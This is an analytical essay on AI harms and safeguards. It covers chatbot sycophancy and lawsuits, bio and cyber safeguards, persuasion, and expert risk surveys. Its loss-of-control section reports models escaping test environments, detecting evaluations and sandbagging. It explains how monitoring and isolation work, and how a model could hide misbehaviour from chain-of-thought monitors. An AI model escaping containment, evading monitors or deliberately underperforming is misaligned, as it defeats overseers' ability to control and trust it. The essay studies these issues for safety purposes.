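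Even a perfect count wouldn't show how many people ChatGPT had harmed. Distress exists in any large population, and the harm a product causes is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it:

$$\text{extra harm} = N\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

Here $N$ is the number of users, $r_1$ is the rate of some harm among them, and $r_0$ is the rate the same people would have had without the product. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If that were also the rate ChatGPT's 800 million users would have had without it, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year. If the product changed that rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent 720 deaths a year. OpenAI's percentages and a few dozen lawsuits are compatible with either an increase or a decrease.

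OpenAI reported in the same announcement that an updated GPT-5 gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in these conversations. Clinicians who compared it with GPT-4o found a smaller drop, of 39–52%, and agreed with one another on only 71–77% of ratings. On an automated test of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%. This probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which lowers the older model's score.

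### What controlled studies have found

Randomized experiments can provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an October 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, found that the 11 models tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when a user described deceiving or hurting someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, sycophantic answers about a personal conflict left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to reconcile. Yet participants rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A developer who trains on user approval would therefore tend to get a more sycophantic model, as OpenAI did. The experiments measured what participants intended to do, and some may have apologised despite those intentions.

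Findings on loneliness are mixed. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al.) found that a conversation with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as one with a person. Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks on either a companion chatbot or word games, and found no significant effect on social health or relationships. Both findings could be true, since a chatbot could relieve loneliness just after a conversation without changing social health over three weeks. But a simple comparison between two groups totaling 183 people would probably miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, so modest benefits or harms remain possible.

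The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a larger trial in 2025, with nearly 1,000 people over four weeks. Those who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned conversation topics and whether people used text or voice, but participants chose how long to spend beyond a daily minimum, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the researchers also couldn't compare users with non-users.

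The most direct evidence on dependence comes from month-long randomized trials by Kirk and colleagues, who varied how strongly a model acted as if it wanted a relationship. Over time, participants enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but grew more attached and wanted AI companionship more. A month of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. Wanting something more while enjoying it less is a recognised feature of dependence, but it is much less severe than the crises described in the lawsuits.

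None of these trials could measure an effect on suicide. At a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year, a year-long trial would need about 260,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of that rate. It would also be unethical to give vulnerable people a chatbot that researchers suspected of endangering them. Companies could instead compare users who received a new safeguard earlier with those who received it later, if they let independent researchers link the data to health records with users' consent.

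### The regulatory response

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. The seven were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders didn't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

California went further the next month with SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. Companies that run companion chatbots must make clear that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable user could think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors that they are talking to AI and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual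 losses, whichever is greater.

The law is better suited to emergencies than to sycophancy. A crisis procedure could have helped in several of the alleged cases. But a reminder that the chatbot is AI probably does little for people who are attached to it despite knowing that. The law also doesn't require companies to test whether their models flatter users.

States have since relied on lawsuits. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Pennsylvania did so in May after a chatbot allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June and eight more states followed on 14 October. Those eight mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they weren't. They cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent. This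 approach has a practical advantage over the wrongful-death suits because a state can challenge a misleading safety claim without proving what caused a particular death.

### Did developers underweight these risks?

OpenAI's own account is the best evidence that they did. The company had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and had research under way on emotional reliance, but it tested for neither before release, although it did test for weapons and hacking risks. It conceded that its process for reviewing model behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its process for the risks it tracked.

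Restoring persuasion to OpenAI's list of tracked risks might not have helped, however, because persuasion tests measure whether a model can change someone's mind, while a sycophantic model agrees with what the person already thinks. The gap was in testing how models tend to behave with ordinary users, which a list of dangerous capabilities can easily leave out.

People who think the risk rankings were right can reply that these harms are product safety problems. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". The comparison fits the GPT-4o update, which engineers fixed by restoring an earlier version. It also makes sense for product testers to handle behavioral faults while pathogen specialists work on pathogens. But calling sycophancy a product problem helps only if the product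 checks cover it, and in April 2025 they didn't. OpenAI also can't rely too heavily on this reply, since it is arguing in court that ChatGPT isn't a product under liability law.

Some of the harm from sycophancy is reversible. The update could be undone, and a user who received bad advice about a quarrel can usually still apologise. But deaths are irreversible, and users' attachment to a model can make it harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested so strongly that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. Reversibility therefore justifies ranking most sycophancy below an engineered pandemic, but does little to justify leaving it untested.

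OpenAI responded quickly to problems with the GPT-4o update, which it began withdrawing three days after completing the rollout. Millions of people had the same problem at once, so the pattern soon showed up in feedback. Harm to one person in a long private conversation doesn't produce such a pattern, and companies have been slower to address it. Character.AI announced that it would end back-and-forth chats for under-18s about a year and a half after Setzer died. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard release tests in October 2025, almost six months after admitting it had missed sycophancy.

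Later safeguards may have helped. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) reports that Kentucky's complaint describes Character.AI chatbots encouraging self-harm in 2025, and that a reporter tried and failed to reproduce that behaviour in October 2026. But a few trial conversations are weak evidence about a service with many users, and the Habib family's account, if accurate, describes a failure at OpenAI six months after the company announced its improvements.

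## How well safeguards work in each domain

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it ran the model on its own computers. Safeguards against weapons and hacking are harder to make work because attackers look for ways around them and can switch to another company's model. A risk's tractability therefore depends on where someone can stop the harm and whether the safeguard still helps once other models have the same ability. It also depends on who pays, because a company may put off a safeguard that costs it money and mostly protects people outside the company.

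### When open-weight models catch up

Most safeguards on a closed model work only because the developer runs it and can watch for misuse, ban users and fix weaknesses. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and run a private copy. The developer then permanently loses those options, as the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains.

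The institute found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier, though this result is weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had lagged by 6 to 10 months. If the length of hacking tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks about a third to a little over half as long as those the leading models can handle.

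Safeguards on closed models are still useful during the lag, which the AI Security Institute calls an "adaptation buffer". If open-weight models catch up after $G$ months and society needs $D$ months to prepare, the period without protection is

$$U = \max(0,\; D - G)$$

Suppose hospitals need nine months to secure their systems against a new kind of attack. They are exposed for one month if the lag is 8 months, the middle of the 2025 range, and for three and a half months if it is 5.5 months, the middle of the 2026 range.

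Open-weight models are also cheap to run. The UK AI Security Institute reports that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

### Biology and chemistry

Safeguards can stop a biological attack at several points. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and add classifiers, which are separate programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply dangerous sequences.

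Refusals and classifiers are the safeguards with the best evidence of how well they work. The AI Security Institute pays experts to try to get past developers' safeguards and records how long it takes them. For two models released six months apart, the time needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. This improvement took deliberate investment. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the institute's figures for a single model, whose safeguards took about five hours to get past for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models weren't much harder to misuse, and differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

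Seven hours of an expert's time is a small obstacle for a well-funded group. A novice would probably need far longer, which matters because much of the concern about AI and biology is about novices. But the institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, and the answers it then got were almost as accurate as an unprotected model's. These safeguards delay attackers and reduce their number, but they don't make a model safe to give to a determined expert.

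Filtering the training data could last longer, because a model can't reveal what it never learned, even after someone downloads it. Early evidence suggests that filtering can keep harmful abilities out of a model while preserving useful ones, but the institute considers it unclear how precise or effective filtering can be in practice. A model with web access might also look up some of the information the developer left out.

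In DNA-synthesis screening, the supplier compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. This doesn't depend on which AI model an attacker used, so it still works after open-weight models catch up. However, it protects little until nearly every supplier takes part. Suppliers pay for the checks, and legitimate laboratories may have to wait longer for their orders. A supplier that screens carefully could lose business to one that doesn't, which is a good argument for making screening a legal requirement.

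Experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues forecast that a package of screening and model safeguards would cut the risk of an epidemic by about two-thirds. They expected a yearly risk of 0.3% without the advance in AI, and relative to that baseline, the package would remove roughly nine-tenths of the risk added by AI.

Chemical weapons also require physical ingredients, and governments control the sale of many of them. But the institute's seven-hour result was for biological misuse, so it doesn't show that chemical safeguards are equally strong. The institute found that protection varied even within a single category of misuse.

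### Cyber offence

A security engineer testing a bank's software and a criminal attacking it may ask a model for the same thing. A classifier given only the request can't tell them apart, and if it blocks both, the bank's software stays vulnerable. Biology has this problem too, but legitimate work probably accounts for a much larger share of advanced hacking requests than of advanced biology requests.

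Developers can vet users before giving them access. OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber functions at release, and it argues that such models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. Vetting costs a developer some sales and requires staff to check applicants. Approved users can still misuse the model or lose control of their accounts.

A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws. After someone finds a flaw, engineers have to write, test and distribute a patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. AI has greatly increased the number of flaws found in some critical software. Unless patching speeds up too, defenders could end up with a long list of unpatched flaws. An attacker who got hold of that list, or found the same flaws independently, could exploit them before they are patched.

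AI may also speed up repairs. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, had one AI attack a system while another defended it over repeated rounds, and found that this increased the share of flaws repaired. But AI can't make a hospital take its old equipment offline to install patches, and the burden of doing so falls on the hospital rather than the AI developer.

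In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK AI Security Institute had seen. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, they would match these two between August and November 2026. The institute cautioned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps. Even so, an organisation that takes a year to install important patches can't rely on the lag to protect it.

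Once everyone has installed a patch for a security flaw, it protects them from that flaw whichever model an attacker uses. This protection therefore lasts much longer than that from controlling access to a model, but patching takes far more people, and each patch fixes only the flaws it was written for.

### Loss of control and AI research automation

In these two domains, safeguards have to guard against the model's own behaviour. Developers use four main methods: alignment training to make harmful behaviour less likely, isolation to limit what the model can reach, monitoring to catch what goes wrong, and safety cases, which require researchers to justify their precautions in advance.

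Using several layers is worthwhile because one may catch what another misses. If $k$ safeguards fail independently with probabilities $m_1, \dots, m_k$, the chance that all of them fail is

$$P = m_1 m_2 \cdots m_k$$

If isolation fails in 10% of dangerous episodes and monitoring independently misses 10%, both fail in 1%. But if the episodes that defeat isolation are also the hardest to notice, both could fail in close to 10%. An AI that is very good at hacking might be able to interfere with both safeguards.

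During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. It had also left out the usual safety guardrails because it expected the test environment to contain the models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* (2026). OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI had good safeguards but wasn't using them on the models it was testing.

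#### Alignment training

OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing harmful behaviour by its models. This means rewarding a model for honesty and for staying within its permissions, and ensuring that it never earns a reward by cheating. The company recommends having AI agents and people clean up training data, and penalising models that try to exploit their tests, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026).

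Developers may have to clean training data very thoroughly. Liu and colleagues found that a model could become dishonest in unrelated areas when only 1–5% of its training examples were flawed, and reducing that share improved honesty only slightly. Written instructions and safety reminders gave only superficial protection against unsafe changes in agents' behavior, so developers can't rely on instructions alone to keep an agent safe.

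It is also hard to know whether alignment training has worked, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI therefore relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment after release, when the model needs wider access to be useful.

#### Isolation

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI cut most of the connections between its training systems and the internet but kept a few for tasks such as logging. It then had AI agents search for weaknesses, using what Business Standard describes as a vast amount of computing power. The agents found vulnerabilities in almost every remaining service that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI fixed the flaws and now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

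These tests are good evidence that the earlier isolation was inadequate, but weaker evidence that the new version is secure, since a more capable model might find something the testers missed. Isolation also can't protect the public from a model after release, because customers want agents that can use the internet.

#### Monitoring

In OpenAI's monitoring system, simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step, and more powerful AI systems investigate anything suspicious. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the model unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Stopping the model could therefore take about an hour.

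OpenAI replayed July's Hugging Face incident and found that its new monitoring system could have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026). However, OpenAI built the system with that incident in mind, so success in the replay is weak evidence of how well it would catch something new.

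An escape in September was a better test of the monitoring because nobody had planned it. The monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. By then the model had reached an outside chatbot, so the monitoring limited the incident rather than preventing it. One success also can't establish a detection rate, because nobody can count the escapes that went unnoticed.

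OpenAI has since made it faster to stop a model. Its new Control Room system stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (2026). If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests to the models until it is working again. This design is safer, but a fault in Control Room can stop the company's research.

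OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to produce output. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as a fifth of a computing cluster, which overstates the amount because clusters also do work that the monitoring doesn't cover.

OpenAI has said it won't pass the cost of its new safety monitoring directly to customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described it as a cost of internal research. But OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra whenever the model uses tools, at "significant compute cost". In the long run, the company has to accept lower profits, raise prices or spend less on something else.

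Monitoring may become less effective as models improve. Some of it relies on chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. OpenAI already uses this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but this works only while the reasoning stays readable and informative. A model penalised in training for writing down a plan to cheat might learn to cheat without writing the plan down. OpenAI therefore tries not to put strong pressure on the reasoning itself during training. Even so, it found Astra harder to monitor than its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

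The AI Security Institute had a related problem detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Detectors that examined a model's internal activity worked well on small models but were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. The institute also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs that models had planned to underperform, and found none. This is reassuring about the models it tested, but it doesn't rule out sandbagging that the search couldn't recognise.

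#### Safety cases and slower development

OpenAI believes developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. It admits that safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power are still a goal. The Insider reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent. A safety case can't stop an escape by itself, but it can reveal before a run starts that nobody has turned on the monitoring, the kind of mistake OpenAI made in July.

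These precautions have delayed research. After its two-week pause in the summer, OpenAI paused its most advanced training for another 11 days in September. It admitted that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays". The delays affect the company that takes the precautions, while its rivals can continue. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a passage in OpenAI's policy that says the company may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

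In AI research automation, isolation and monitoring can stop an AI system from breaking the rules, but they don't slow down one that follows them. If the danger is that research moves too fast for people to check, the most direct safeguard is to limit its pace, but a company that does this alone must be willing to fall behind its competitors.

### Persuasion

Persuasion has no physical bottleneck like the materials and laboratory a biological attacker needs. A propagandist needs only a model and a way to reach people. Developers also can't easily separate harmful persuasion from honest argument. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories, according to Fortune. A model could use the same skill to persuade people to believe such theories.

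A developer could ban arguments about elections, but that would also stop a student from practising for a debate. It could also forbid false claims, which would be worth doing for other reasons, but an influence operation can still mislead people with selected true facts.

Liu and colleagues report the largest measured improvement. Their training reduced shifts in models' opinions by up to 62% without harming the models' general abilities. The training was meant to make models harder to persuade, and the tests involved models persuading other models. It could protect an AI agent from persuasion by other agents, but the results don't show that people would be harder to persuade.

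Safeguards on closed models also provide little lasting protection here, because a propagandist can train a small open-weight model to persuade about as well as a much larger commercial one. That leaves measures outside the model, such as finding networks of fake accounts. Social media companies pay for most of that work and can do it without deciding whether an argument is honest.

Ordinary chatbot use may also need less fixing. In an experiment by the AI Security Institute, people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained as much accurate knowledge as people who searched the internet, and both groups believed less misinformation afterwards. The institute notes that other studies have found otherwise. If the result holds, developers should concentrate on people who deliberately use AI to mislead others, since restricting every political conversation would do little to prevent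 harm.

### Sycophancy and emotional dependence

Sycophancy is easier to reduce because developers control its main causes. They can change the reward in training, test for flattery before release, and withdraw a model that fails. OpenAI's updated GPT-5 gave fewer unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations, though nobody has measured how many people this protected from harm.

These changes need no new science and little extra computing power, but the company could lose users, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred flattering answers. If a less flattering ChatGPT lost 1% of its 800 million weekly users, 8 million people would leave. A company that judges updates by whether people like them could wrongly conclude that an effective safeguard had made the product worse.

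Dependence on AI is harder to reduce once it has formed. In a representative British survey by the AI Security Institute, 33% of people had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year and 4% did so every day. During one Character.AI outage, posts on a forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the normal rate. Many people who posted during outages described withdrawal symptoms, such as anxiety and restlessness. Forum members are probably more attached than typical users, but their reactions suggest that companies should limit dependence early rather than cut people off suddenly.

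Open-weight models undermine safeguards against flattery less than those in other domains, because most users aren't trying to defeat them. A fix to a popular chatbot protects the people who keep using it, even if a more flattering model exists. But the users most attached to flattery may switch, and the next round of training could bring the flattery back.

### Effort, effect and durability

The ratings for effort and durability in this table are rough judgments, since nobody has measured the domains on a common scale.

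| Domain | Effort to build | Share of risk removed | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Moderate for classifiers, high for DNA screening | About two-thirds of epidemic risk for a full package, according to expert forecasts | Months for classifiers, years for screening |
| Cyber offence | Moderate for vetted access, very high for patching | Not measured | 4–7 months for vetted access, lasting for each patched flaw |
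| Loss of control and AI research automation | High, including about 20% extra on monitored inference | Not measured | Uncertain, because newer models may be harder to monitor |
| Persuasion | Unknown, because there is no proven method | Not measured in people | Short for safeguards on closed models |
| Sycophancy and dependence | Low, apart from lost engagement | Not measured, though poor responses fell by 39–80% in OpenAI's evaluations | Until retraining or until users switch |

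In biology and cyber offence, safeguards that a single company can add quickly tend to soon become less useful because of open-weight models. DNA screening and patching last longer but need cooperation from thousands of organisations. Sycophancy is an exception because one company can cheaply make a fairly durable improvement if it accepts the effect on its business.

Judging tractability over a short period favours safeguards that work quickly. Suppose a risk causes harm $H$ every year and there are two hypothetical programmes to reduce it. A classifier costs $10 million and immediately removes half the harm for six months, preventing $0.25H$. A screening programme costs $100 million and achieves nothing for three years, then removes 30% of the harm for ten years, preventing $3H$. The screening programme prevents more harm per million dollars ($0.03H$, compared with $0.025H$ for the classifier),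 but it would look worthless if judged after two years.

Low tractability is therefore sometimes a reason to run a longer programme. The same may be true of research that experts call intractable with only a small two-year grant. But the longer programme could fail, and in the example screening loses its advantage if its chance of working falls below about 83%. A funder should ask what has to happen before the safeguard works, who has to cooperate, and whether those steps can be finished before the harm becomes likely.

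The two kinds of safeguard can also support each other, but in the example classifiers don't work for long enough to cover the three-year wait for screening. A classifier protects a particular capability only until an open-weight model has it, which takes 4 to 7 months. Developers can add classifiers to every new closed model, but those won't restrict the older capabilities that people can already download. A funder who wants screening in time therefore has to start before tests show that the danger has arrived.

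A long programme is harder to justify when nobody knows what a working safeguard would look like, as with persuasion. More years of funding can help DNA suppliers agree on a standard, but they won't by themselves produce a test that separates manipulation from honest argument. Small trials of several approaches are a better start for persuasion. These could include warning people about a chatbot's sponsor or giving them access to a chatbot that argues the other side. If one approach reliably reduces the persuasive effect, the funder can pay for a larger programme.

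## What expert panels rank highest

Nobody has measured likelihood, severity and tractability on one scale for every risk domain, so people who need a ranking often ask experts. In two surveys on AI, Saeri and colleagues asked experts which risks would do the most harm by 2030, and O'Brien and colleagues asked which lines of research would do most to prevent severe harm.

### Twenty-four risks, rated by 272 experts

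The study by Saeri's team, led from MIT and published in June 2026, uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. "Substantial", the middle level, meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" went up to a million deaths or $10 billion. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion, or something comparable such as the global collapse of democracy. The severity score is the average level:

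$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that an expert gave to level $k$. The table shows the five highest scores under "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks.

| Risk | What it covers | Severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI with skills such as deception, hacking or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
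| Competitive dynamics | Races that lead developers or states to release unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to attack others | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralization | AI concentrating wealth and power in a few hands | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | AI inadvertently spreading errors | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The first- and fifth-ranked risks differ by only 0.05 points. Between 68 and 120 experts claimed expertise in each of these five risks. If 80 people rate a risk and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average has a standard error of about 0.09, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance and isn't a reason to fund one of the five over another.

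The chances of catastrophe differ more. The severity score doesn't show this because it counts every step between levels equally. Moving one percentage point of probability from "negligible" to "minor" raises the score as much as moving it from "severe" to "catastrophic", although the second change could involve a million times as much damage. Ranked by chance of catastrophe, false information would be seventh at best, behind the other four risks in the table as well as AI misalignment (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%).

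The categories are also too broad for some of the choices funders face. "Weapons and cyberattacks" combines hacking with biological weapons, so the result can't help a foundation choose between them. "Dangerous capabilities" includes hacking, weapons design, persuasion and AI development. Competitive dynamics is more a cause of harm than a type of harm. Peter Slattery, a member of the team, told MIT's Sloan business school that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

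### An elastic definition of catastrophe

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. A loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe even without a million deaths, and some experts reached that figure by adding up ordinary losses. Several treated the threshold as $20 billion a year for five years, and one wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks already exceed that. Anyone who believed this should have put the chance of catastrophe close to 100%. The panel's average for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, so many of the others must have had a different kind of event in mind or estimated the damage differently.

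Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, because the team raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot test.

The Delphi study's definition equates one death with $100,000, while OpenAI's 2025 framework equates one death or grave injury with $100 million. Relative to deaths, financial harms therefore qualify far more easily in the Delphi study, which favours risks such as fraud and unemployment over pandemics. The team acknowledges that its thresholds may not be equivalent across types of harm, and that small changes to them could move individual risks across the 10% line.

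MIT Sloan presents the results as far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk. Saeri and colleagues make a similar comparison but warn that their percentages summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Engineers can estimate the chance of a dam failing from records of other dams. For several of the surveyed risks, including misalignment and power centralization, no such record exists, and the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

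### What the fall under mitigation means

The experts also rated each risk on the assumption that companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it. Every severity score fell, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, but five risks still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe:

- dangerous capabilities (12%)
- weapons and cyberattacks (12%)
- environmental harm (12%)
- inequality and unemployment (11%)
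- power centralization (11%)

The experts weren't asked how tractable each risk was, so the size of each fall isn't a measure of tractability. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, nevertheless introduces some of their comments as views on tractability.

One problem is that the same proportional cut takes more points off a higher risk. If safeguards removed 45% of every risk, a 20% chance of catastrophe would drop by 9 points and a 10% chance by only 4.5. Dangerous capabilities (21.5% to 12%) and weapons and cyberattacks (21% to 12%) fit this pattern, since both fell by a little over 40%. Competitive dynamics fell by more, from 16.6% to about 7%. That might mean races are unusually easy to slow down, but the scenario assumes that companies and governments are already trying to slow them, and getting them to try is usually the hard part.

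Some experts may also have expected more improvement in areas where safeguards were already under way, and extra money might add little there. Tractability is the risk removed by a given amount of effort, but the scenario didn't say how much effort to assume. The team deliberately left this out because it feared that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would skew the answers. As a result, one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a new regulator that could block releases.

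The experts' answers about who should act suggest that even pragmatic efforts could be hard to get. Experts considered AI users and the public most vulnerable to almost every risk, but they gave most of the responsibility to governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI. Developers have limited reason to pay for safeguards that mostly protect other people.

### Why overreliance worries experts more than its score suggests

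Saeri's team also let all 272 experts choose the risks that concerned them most, up to three of the 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6%. If every expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5% of them.

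Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth in this list but only twentieth in severity. Part of the gap may be because only the 111 people who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity, while everyone could name it as a concern. People outside the field may have been reacting to news stories about chatbots.

The severity scale is also poorly suited to this kind of harm. Its ten areas include physical harm, financial loss and privacy, but not loneliness, dependence or weakened judgment. Someone who gives up their friends for a chatbot would score very low on it unless they were also physically harmed. One expert feared that overreliance would grow unnoticed and become very hard to reverse once institutions depended on AI, a harm that is difficult to measure in deaths or dollars. The survey can't separate these explanations, but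 the gap is a good reason not to use the severity score alone for emotional and social harms.

### Research priorities from 53 experts

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the survey by O'Brien and colleagues in May 2025. The team invited 515 researchers, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. The survey covered 105 areas of technical research, and respondents rated those they knew well. An area's "promise" is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating. Tractability ratings were based on what $10 million could achieve in two years.

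| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
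| Testing hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Three or four people are too few to produce an exact ranking. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had given it a 3 instead of a 5, its promise score would have fallen to 18.4 and it would have dropped to sixth place. The three importance ratings for weapons testing must have been 5, 5 and 4, and the usual 95% confidence interval for their average starts at 3.2 and extends past the top of the scale.

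The survey's best-supported result is the sixth-place ranking of research on detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities, such as when a model deliberately does badly on a safety test. Sixteen people rated this area and agreed closely, with a confidence interval for its importance of about 4.0 to 4.7. Broad patterns are more reliable than individual rankings because they draw on more people. Six of the ten highest-ranked areas involve better tests for dangerous capabilities, while theoretical work on how neural networks learn is mostly near the bottom.

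In their summary for funders, O'Brien and colleagues recommend spending on tests for dangerous capabilities and on monitoring, citing "strong expert consensus". Nine people gave similar ratings to monitoring agents, so the phrase is fair there, but it is too strong for weapons testing, where only three people's ratings agreed.

The team left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them, and a funder could easily mistake these gaps for low scores. The missing areas include everything under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of how well AI can automate AI research, which is one of the fastest-moving risk domains. They also include research on preventing AI from concentrating power, a risk that the Delphi panel put among its top five.

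### Who was on the panels

People who worry about a risk are more likely to study it and to answer a survey about it. About 20% of the experts Saeri's team invited by email or through colleagues' nominations completed the survey. Others joined through professional contacts or volunteered through a public form. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America. Only nine people said they worked for a leading AI company.

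The experts rated only their own subjects, so a different group judged each risk. The people who rated cyberattacks may simply have used the scale more pessimistically than those who rated discrimination. Asking everyone to rate everything would remove this problem, but many ratings would then come from people who knew little about the subject. A practical compromise would be to have all the experts also rate a few common risks, and use those ratings to adjust for how harshly each person scores.

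O'Brien's team had a similar difficulty, because it mainly invited people whose papers were cited as examples in the survey's list of research areas. Those people know the work best, but they also benefit if funders think it important. The answers were anonymous, so the team couldn't check whether people favoured their own specialties.

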